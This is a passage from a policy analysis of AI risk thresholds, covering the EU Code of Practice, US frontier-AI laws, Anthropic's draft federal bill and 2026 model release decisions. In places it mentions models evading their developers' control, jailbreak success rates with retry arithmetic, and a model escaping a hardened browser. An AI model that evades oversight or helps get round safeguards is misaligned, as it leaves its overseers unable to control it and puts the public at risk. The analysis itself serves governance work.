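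Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, draw a different lesson from nuclear history in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that Cold War risk analyses set levels of risk that society accepts for safety-critical and defence systems. In their view, AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with their own vague alternatives, and have taken over decisions about acceptable harm that belong to the public. They want foundation models (general-purpose models like those behind chatbots) to meet the existing risk thresholds when used in military or other critical systems.

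Their argument is persuasive for those uses. If a utility wanted a language model to help operate a reactor's safety equipment, the NRC would already have limits on core damage, and the utility would have to show that the model kept the plant within them. If nobody could estimate the model's failure rate, that would be a reason to keep it out of the control room rather than to invent a weaker test. The existing limits are much less helpful for the public release of a model, because no regulator has decided how much extra cybercrime a product may cause. Even the nuclear limits were not fully settled during the Cold War. The NRC adopted its safety goals 11 years after the first risk study, following public consultation, and in 2026 it was still arguing with applicants about whether they had to use them.

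## The EU Code of Practice: acceptance criteria that allow risk estimates

European regulators have not decided how much extra cybercrime a model may cause either. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their most capable models, and many have chosen to show compliance by following a code of practice. Under the Code, each company writes down in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and it may not release a model that fails its own criteria. It must also estimate the risk, but the estimate can be in words rather than numbers and is only one of the things the company has to consider.

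### Legal standing and signatories

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign have to show compliance in other ways.

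By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few signatories whose models have systemic risk.

### How a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable

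A signatory must carry out a full assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios, gathers outside evidence such as incident records, tests the model and builds a risk model.

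The Code then requires the company to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" using at least state-of-the-art methods. The company can choose the format of the estimate. The Code's examples include a percentage range multiplied by a range of damage in euros, and a single word such as "moderate".

Next, the company applies the acceptance criteria in its safety framework. For the four risks above, it must define tiers by what a model can do. It "may additionally" include risk estimates, the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

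A risk estimate can therefore supplement a capability tier but can't replace it. A company could rely on a risk threshold alone only for a risk outside the main list of four, and only if tiers don't suit that risk. This exception is odd because researchers have put much of their effort into estimating risks on that list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The arrangement resembles what Koessler and colleagues recommended, which was that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds and use risk estimates as a check. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code, so the resemblance is not independent support for their advice.

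The company must also leave a safety margin for improvements in the model after testing, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that attackers get around. The Code mentions weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as possible sources of error. In the invented case with a capability threshold of 12 successful break-ins out of 20, the company might treat a model that scores 10 as having crossed the threshold. The Code has no formula for choosing between 10 and, say, 8.

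If the company finds the risks acceptable, it may proceed. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Where necessary, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model in the meantime.

The company then has to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes the risk estimates, details of the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the terms used for risk thresholds, the estimate only informs the finding that a risk is acceptable, and that finding determines whether the model is released. The company chooses the limit, makes the estimate and reaches the finding.

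### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

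The European Commission says the AI Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when these are not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to the Mondaq article, one set of requests concerned safety, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models.

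A regulator needs technical capacity to check a company's risk estimate, as well as the right to see it. The NRC has its own risk models for this purpose. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the AI models it supervises change several times a year.

The office may also have little power over models before they reach the market. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the AI Act. Signatories promise to apply their acceptance criteria to development and internal use, but if Huijts is right, the office could struggle to enforce that promise in a case like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal evaluation.

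### How developers have filled in the criteria

Companies had published most of their frameworks before the office could enforce anything. The December 2025 grading by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI covered only these documents. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for partial treatment, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will".

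Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while the other nine companies scored below 10%. The main problem was that none of them combined a level of harm with a probability, though several did describe the harm, as the table shows.

| Company | Harm described in its framework | Score for describing a tolerance in words |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Specific outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from scams | 75% |
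| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure | 50% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | At least 50% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with no definition of these terms | 10% |

xAI's figures resemble those in American laws, but they don't show how much risk xAI would accept. A one in ten chance of 100 deaths and a one in a million chance are equally compatible with them. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company documented how it had set its tolerance, and none had a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around them.

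These scores don't show that any company has broken the Code, because SaferAI's criteria require a tolerance that combines probability and severity, whereas the Code accepts capability tiers and verbal estimates. The scoring is also partly subjective, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework, so the gap between 16% and 22% may not mean much. The absence of any stated probability, however, doesn't depend on the scoring.

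The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with the Code's rule on acceptance criteria. It found mostly capability thresholds described in words, with little explanation of how the companies had chosen them. Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The institute describes the rule as requiring measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, which is somewhat stricter than the rule's text.

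Only xAI had numerical thresholds for most of its risks. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The Future of Life Institute points out that xAI did not connect either figure to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. The thresholds are measurable, but they don't indicate how much harm xAI expects from a model that meets them.

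Anthropic's policy has since moved further from the measurable tiers that the Code requires, because version 3.2 no longer specifies which test results would cross a threshold. Anthropic may meet that requirement in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025, which SaferAI did not grade. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work aligns with the Code.

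The AI Office has also restricted a common exception, the marginal-risk clause, which lets a company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such clauses in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the office said in August 2026 that companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. To supply that evidence, a company would have to estimate the risk with and without its own release.

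### What better estimates could change under the existing text

As estimation methods improve, the obligation to use state-of-the-art methods becomes more demanding, even if the Code is not amended. A company could still report its result as "moderate", but it would have to show that it reached that rating with a method as good as the best available.

Companies could also include probability and harm in their tiers. Suppose a company's next cyber tier begins when a model completes at least 12 of 20 break-ins and its release would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by more than one percentage point. A model that completes 14 break-ins but is estimated to add only 0.5 points stays below the tier, so the company avoids extra safeguards because of the low estimate. If the company replaces "and" with "or", the same model reaches the tier whatever the estimate, and the estimate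 can only make the rule stricter. The Code seems to allow both versions. Using "and" is defensible only once estimates have a good record. Until then, "or" makes sense because a mistaken estimate can't keep a model with a dangerous capability below the tier.

That record could also determine the size of the safety margin. Let k be the factor by which the true risk exceeds the estimate in no more than 5% of cases. Then

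highest acceptable estimate = limit ÷ k

With a limit of one percentage point, the highest acceptable estimate is 0.1 points if k is 10, 0.33 if k is 3 and 0.67 if k is 1.5. A model with an estimated risk of 0.5 points would pass only with the smallest margin. This would reward companies for measuring risk more accurately, as the NRC's rules reward nuclear operators. With a capability tier alone, a company can't work out what margin it needs, because it doesn't know how much risk corresponds to two more successful break-ins.

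By the rule of three, supporting the 5% figure takes about 60 independent comparisons with no underestimate larger than k. Companies could collect that many only for individual steps, such as how often a filter misses a harmful request. The Code already requires one kind of forecast that outsiders can check. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and they may give a probability distribution. If the AI Office compared these forecasts with what happened, it would soon know which companies' forecasts tend to be inaccurate.

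A company can combine separate margins into one. Suppose the risk estimate could be too low by a factor of 3, and the estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the risk could be off by a factor of 2. Multiplying the two factors gives a margin of 6. If the two errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a margin of about 3.7 is enough. If one flaw could cause both errors, the company needs the margin of 6.

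Better estimates would also help signatories meet the requirement to show that the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. Overall risk is hard to assess with capability tiers, because nobody can add a "High" in biology to a "High" in cybersecurity. But if a release adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe of a given size through biology, 0.5 through cyberattacks and 0.3 through loss of control, the total is about 1.2 points, which exceeds a one-point limit even though each risk alone is below it.

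Finally, the AI Office and a company could argue about specific inputs. Suppose a company estimates an added risk of 0.3 points, assuming that its filter misses 1% of harmful requests. The office's evaluators test the filter and find that it misses 5%. If the risk is proportional to the miss rate, the estimate rises to 1.5 points and the model fails the acceptance criterion. If the company had written only "moderate", it could insist that the risk was still moderate. Some disputes would remain, such as how many people will try to misuse the model.

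### What would need guidance or new text

Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the AI Act, so the office could explain what "measurable" means, how a company should derive its margin from past errors, and which baseline it should use. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) could serve as a model. It interprets the Code's rules on who at a company is responsible for managing risk, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides recommendations and a checklist. A similar report on acceptance criteria could recommend that different people produce and check each risk estimate.

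But guidance can't easily contradict the Code's text. The Code would need an amendment before companies could use risk thresholds alone for the four main risks, or before the office could insist on numerical estimates. A common limit for all companies would also need an amendment, because the Code leaves each signatory to choose and justify its own criteria. Even a common limit would not prevent risk creep across the industry, since signatories assess only the risks "stemming from the model".

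### What experts want from thresholds

Before the Code was finished, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford asked experts what thresholds should do and who should set them (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers. In September and October 2024, 166 of those invited rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

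| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Companies should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Companies should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
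| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

Respondents wanted capability thresholds (1.13) about as much as risk thresholds (1.07), and were nearly neutral about compute thresholds (0.28). They also wanted separate risk thresholds for different harms (1.22). Private-sector respondents were neutral on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (−0.08), while others tended to agree that they should (0.70).

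The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they were. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper that recommended using risk thresholds to inform decisions, and the questionnaire used many of that paper's distinctions. The averages show what this group thought in 2024, before anyone had published an estimate like the $67.9 billion figure for cybercrime.

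Better methods for estimating risk might not be enough to win support for a strict decision rule. Respondents agreed that reliable methods were lacking (1.23), but they agreed more strongly that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Under the Code, companies still choose their own limits, subject to the AI Office's supervision, and they need only disclose whether outsiders influence their decisions to proceed.

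## United States laws and bills: a stated amount of harm without a stated probability

American lawmakers have specified how much harm they want to prevent, whereas the EU Code leaves that to each company. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a federal bill that Anthropic has drafted, all concern incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. None of them sets the probability of such an incident above which somebody has to act, which a risk threshold also needs.

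### Three state laws with one definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The last condition seems to exclude attacks that criminals direct with a model's help, although these are a large part of what cyber risk models count.

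New York used the same definition when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2026, and Illinois used it in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

A very unlikely risk can still be foreseeable if somebody has thought of it. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the laws don't define it, so it is unclear whether it covers a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss (an expected loss of $10 million a year) or a one in a million chance ($1,000 a year). An earlier version of New York's law came closer to stating a probability. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, that is a far higher probability than any risk threshold in nuclear power or aviation.

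The table compares the three laws with Anthropic's draft.

| Text | Words for likelihood | What follows | Who judges likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | "Foreseeable and material" | The same, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office | The developer |
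| Illinois SB 315 | "Foreseeable and material" | The same as New York, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer; an auditor checks compliance |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | "Foreseeable, imminent" | A court may suspend a model | An evaluator, the Commerce Department and a judge |

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A large developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer sets these capability thresholds itself. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model.

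Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk does not in itself violate any of these duties. The attorneys general of California and New York can sue a large developer for failing to publish a document or report an incident, for misleading the public, or for not following its own framework. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Illinois also has penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

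The state laws make little use of the word "imminent". A developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The deadline for other critical incidents is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Illinois's auditors must have access to unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. But the auditors check whether the company complies with the law, which includes following its own framework. They don't decide whether the risk is acceptable, so a company with lax thresholds could pass every audit.

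Better risk estimates would still have some effect under these laws. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. As methods improve, a developer will find it harder to defend a carelessly low estimate as reasonable. But the rule also gives developers a reason to avoid numbers, because "0.01%" is easier to disprove than "low".

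State officials could also propose adding a probability. New York's office must recommend any changes to the law in its yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so from 2029. California's Department of Technology reviews which models and developers the law should cover, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to Reuters' account in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the state laws. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

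Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency or official could suspend one. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the Commerce Department could not suspend a model on its own authority.

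This draft would give the government a power that the three state laws lack, but only under a much stricter condition. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 5% chance that a model will help someone kill more than 50 people within the next two years. That is at least 2.5 expected deaths, and the risk is clearly foreseeable. Whether it is imminent depends on the definition. If "imminent" means likely, 5% is too low. If it means soon, the attack may be too far off, since a biological weapon can take years to develop. If it means possible at any moment, the model qualifies. The evaluator, the department and the judge could each read the word differently, and a more accurate estimate of the probability would not settle which reading is correct.

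The delay matters most for models with published weights, because a court can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A suspension would achieve very little by the time harm was imminent in the strict sense.

Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Illinois has the same rule for its auditors. The rule prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator whose findings led to a suspension might still lose the next contract. The Shuttle's history shows how far pressure can distort an estimate even without a formal limit. Evaluators would have less reason to please developers if the Commerce Department assigned them from its register and collected their fees from the developers.

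The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and create federal duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and senators from both parties have drafted a third bill.

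AI safety advocates were harsher, saying the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 20 October, Anthropic had said it would revise the bill.

### A suspension without a published threshold

The federal government had already stopped a frontier model that year without any such law. In June, according to CNA, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's account, as reported by The News International, is that access to two models stopped on 12 June because of restrictions under US export controls, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

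Congress has not passed a federal AI law, so no statute set how much risk a model could pose before the government stopped it. Export controls limit who may receive a technology, and officials can apply them without estimating the probability of harm. The government may have had good reasons for the suspension, possibly including intelligence it could not share. But without a published threshold, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could have worked out beforehand which model the government would stop, or how much safer that model would have to be to return.

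Anthropic's draft would apparently prevent a repeat, because only a judge could suspend a model. The government had just suspended Anthropic, so the company has an obvious interest in that rule. The rule is still reasonable if the judge has a clear standard to apply, but "imminent" is not clear enough.

### What a probability would need around it

A legislature could complete the threshold by adding a probability. For example, a hypothetical clause could prohibit developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would raise the chance of such an incident within the next 12 months by more than 0.1 percentage points. How strict the clause is in practice would depend on several other choices as well as the 0.1 figure.

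Koessler and colleagues suggest that measuring risk over 12 months would suit the business cycle, but point out that it could exclude biological weapons that take several years to develop. A model that helped with a three-year project might add almost nothing to the risk in the project's first year. A longer period would include that harm, but forecasters would have to guess how attackers and defences will change.

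Lawmakers also have to specify where harm must occur to count. Developers sell their models worldwide, so Koessler and colleagues think harm anywhere in the world may have to count. An American law that counted only American victims would leave out about 96% of the world's population.

The state laws already partly set the baseline. They exclude the risk from information available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information found in textbooks, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. This is stricter than comparing a new model with everything already on the market. It also avoids a problem that Koessler and colleagues describe, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

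Finally, the clause has to say what to do about uncertainty. Suppose a model's evaluators think there is a two-thirds chance that it adds 0.05 points of risk and a one-third chance that it adds 0.3. The added risk is probably below 0.1, so a judge who asks what is more likely than not would allow the release. But the average is

(2/3 × 0.05) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.13 points

A judge who uses the average would stop it. With more evidence, evaluators might learn which of the two figures is right, and then both judges would agree. Until then, the outcome depends on a rule the legislature has to write.

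### Three ways to choose an acceptable level

Existing limits would give lawmakers little guidance, since the yearly risk they treat as acceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite for this range, Britain's limits for transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end, with a risk above one in 10,000 unacceptable and one below one in a million acceptable. Switzerland's limits for fixed installations and tunnels are one in a billion and one in a hundred billion. A yearly risk of one in ten million would therefore be acceptable under the British limits but 100 times the higher Swiss limit. Some of the difference may come from what each limit covers, because a limit on one tunnel has to be stricter than a limit on all of a country's tunnels combined.

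This disagreement may matter less for AI than it seems. The 0.1 percentage points in the invented clause equal one in 1,000, ten times the level that Britain considers unacceptable. Lawmakers who copied either country's limits would have to reject any model that added that much to the risk of an accident on this scale. The choice between the two limits would matter only for estimates below one in 10,000, and evaluators cannot yet measure risks that small.

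Koessler and colleagues identify three main ways regulators choose a level, one of which is to look at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or one in 8,500. If lawmakers allowed AI 1% of that risk, they would accept 400 expected deaths a year, the same as a 0.4% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000. Many people would object that drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas the victims of an epidemic may never have used AI. People may also tolerate 40,000 road deaths only because they see no alternative.

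Most regulators seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. Many limit the risk to any one person to a one in a million chance of death a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence for that figure if they copied it from each other. The limit also doesn't transfer easily to AI. It means very few expected deaths among people who live near a chemical plant, but 340 a year among all 340 million Americans, equivalent to a disaster that kills 1,000 people about every three years. Britain's limit for accidents of that size is one in a million years. Lawmakers could cite precedent to justify either figure.

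The third way is to compare costs and benefits, which few regulators have done systematically. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators did it. The regulators started with aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and calculated how many deaths it causes for a given amount of benefit, measured by company revenue. Then they applied the same ratio to shipping. If the ratio were one death per $2 billion of revenue (an invented figure), an AI industry with $200 billion in annual revenue would be allowed 100 expected deaths a year, and 1,000 if its revenue grew tenfold. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may not reflect scientific advances and it includes money from criminals' subscriptions.

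Cost-benefit analysis also requires a dollar value for each life saved. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people from 1% to 0.4%. It saves six expected lives a year. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $60 million and the safeguard is worth buying. At $5 million per life, the benefit is only $30 million, but a regulator could still require the safeguard under Britain's rule, which exempts a company only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" means more than three times the benefit, the company has to spend up to $90 million. The decision depends on the value of a life and the meaning of "grossly", even though everyone in this example agrees on the measurements.

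### Dividing one national limit

The state laws, like the EU Code, apply to each developer separately, so they can't prevent risk creep across the industry. Preventing it would require a limit on total risk, which a regulator would then have to divide among developers. Rocket launches offer a simple precedent. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to the sum of the earlier three.

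Dividing a limit among competitors is harder. Suppose the national limit is one percentage point a year for all frontier models together. Four companies offer ten models between them. The largest company has five models and 70% of all use, and the smallest has one model and 1%.

| How the regulator divides one point | Largest company's share | Smallest company's share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
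| Equally among companies | 0.25 points | 0.25 points | A company could split itself in two to get a second share |
| Equally among models | 0.50 points | 0.10 points | A company could release more versions |
| In proportion to use | 0.70 points | 0.01 points | Newcomers get almost nothing |

If the smallest company's model adds 0.08 points, it can stay on the market under an equal division among companies or models, but not under a division by use, even though its risk is the same in every case. Use is also a poor guide to danger, since a little-used model with published weights can add more risk than a popular one with good safeguards. Under any of these rules, the regulator would also need to reserve a share for new companies or reduce existing shares whenever one arrived.

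A smaller share of the allowed risk also requires a more accurate estimate. If a model's risk is estimated at 0.02 points and the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk could be as high as 0.2 points. That is under a one-point limit, but it is twice the 0.1 points allowed to a model that gets a tenth of the total.

The risks of separate models also don't add up neatly, because an attacker who loses access to one can often switch to another. Suppose either of two similar models would raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.6 points on its own, and both together raise it by 0.7. If the regulator assesses each model as if the other didn't exist, the total appears to be 1.2 points, which is over the national limit. If it assesses each as an addition to the other, each adds only 0.1, and the total appears to be 0.2. Both totals are wrong. One solution is to average what each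 model adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

(0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.35 points each

The two shares then add up to the true total of 0.7. But each company would be held responsible for 0.35 points, even though withdrawing its model alone would reduce the risk by only 0.1. A company would have reason to call this unjust, but the regulator could fairly reply that otherwise nobody would be responsible for most of the risk.

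### Who should make these choices

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds for intolerable risk, because everyone bears the risk. They point out that food and drug regulators don't let manufacturers alone decide whether their products are safe. They also doubt that industry bodies can fill this role as long as nearly all of their funding comes from the leading developers.

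The need to divide a limit among companies adds a practical argument, since no company can assign shares to its competitors. A company also can't easily keep to a strict limit alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that if one developer adopts weaker conditions for adding safeguards, others come under pressure to match it, and that a common minimum would reduce this pressure. It quotes Google DeepMind's statement in its framework that society gets effective protection "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A single state would also struggle to divide a national limit, which is a good argument for federal law, though Anthropic's draft contains no such limit.

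Public bodies have weaknesses too. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, elections can change an agency's priorities, and the June suspension shows that a government can make a far-reaching decision without publishing a threshold. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey preferred panels of different stakeholders to governments acting alone. Such a panel could propose the acceptable level and the rule for dividing it, and explain its reasons. Congress could then adopt or amend the proposal in public. Independent evaluators would estimate each model's risk, and a judge asked to suspend a model would have a figure to compare the estimate with.

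## Release decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, with and without a risk threshold

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how widely to release models that could break into real computer systems. Neither company has published a comparison of a risk estimate with a numerical limit for any of the four decisions in the table.

| Model | Main evidence | Rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Hacking ability below OpenAI's top threshold | OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity | Public release with safeguards |
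| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Hacking ability | No cyber threshold | Restricted access |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Previously unknown flaws found in a hardened browser and operating system | OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity | Public release, with advanced cyber work for a few testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Worse results than its predecessor in two safety evaluations | A safety and alignment bar, with no figure given | Shelved |

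### Two capable models in April

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI first treated a model as being at this level in February 2026, and has since said that it assessed Astra's predecessors as High too.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It is supposed to evaluate how likely severe harm is with safeguards in place. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. But OpenAI has never said what probability of severe harm would be too high.

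Anthropic had no cyber threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its policy that advanced hacking ability might pose serious risks, but it left the threshold undecided and dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic still evaluates its models' hacking skills, but its policy doesn't require it to add safeguards, whatever the results. The policy also reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so tens of billions of dollars in extra phishing and ransomware losses might not count.

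Anthropic had no cyber threshold but restricted Mythos Preview anyway. OpenAI had one and sold GPT-5.5 to the public, although the model had done almost as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's first tests. These two cases can't show that thresholds make developers less careful, but they show that having a threshold is a poor guide to how widely a company will release a model. Anthropic's decision was cautious, but because it followed no published rule, outsiders could not tell what would make the company release Mythos Preview more widely, or whether it would treat the next model the same way.

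### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

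In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would be Critical. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have learned about those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious ones made public more recently. During that test, the model found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI still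 had to judge how far these results would generalise.

The Critical rating meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, but it didn't establish whether the ones OpenAI had built were strong enough. OpenAI wrote that it believed these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In the announcement, it didn't state a probability or expected amount of harm, or name the person or committee that made the decision.

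It does contain figures that could go into an estimate. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also has other protections, including classifiers and the detection of suspicious accounts. A risk estimate would need to account for how often those protections miss the requests that the model fails to refuse.

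The release was less limited than the Critical rating might suggest. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI restricted one use, advanced cybersecurity work, to a small group of testers.

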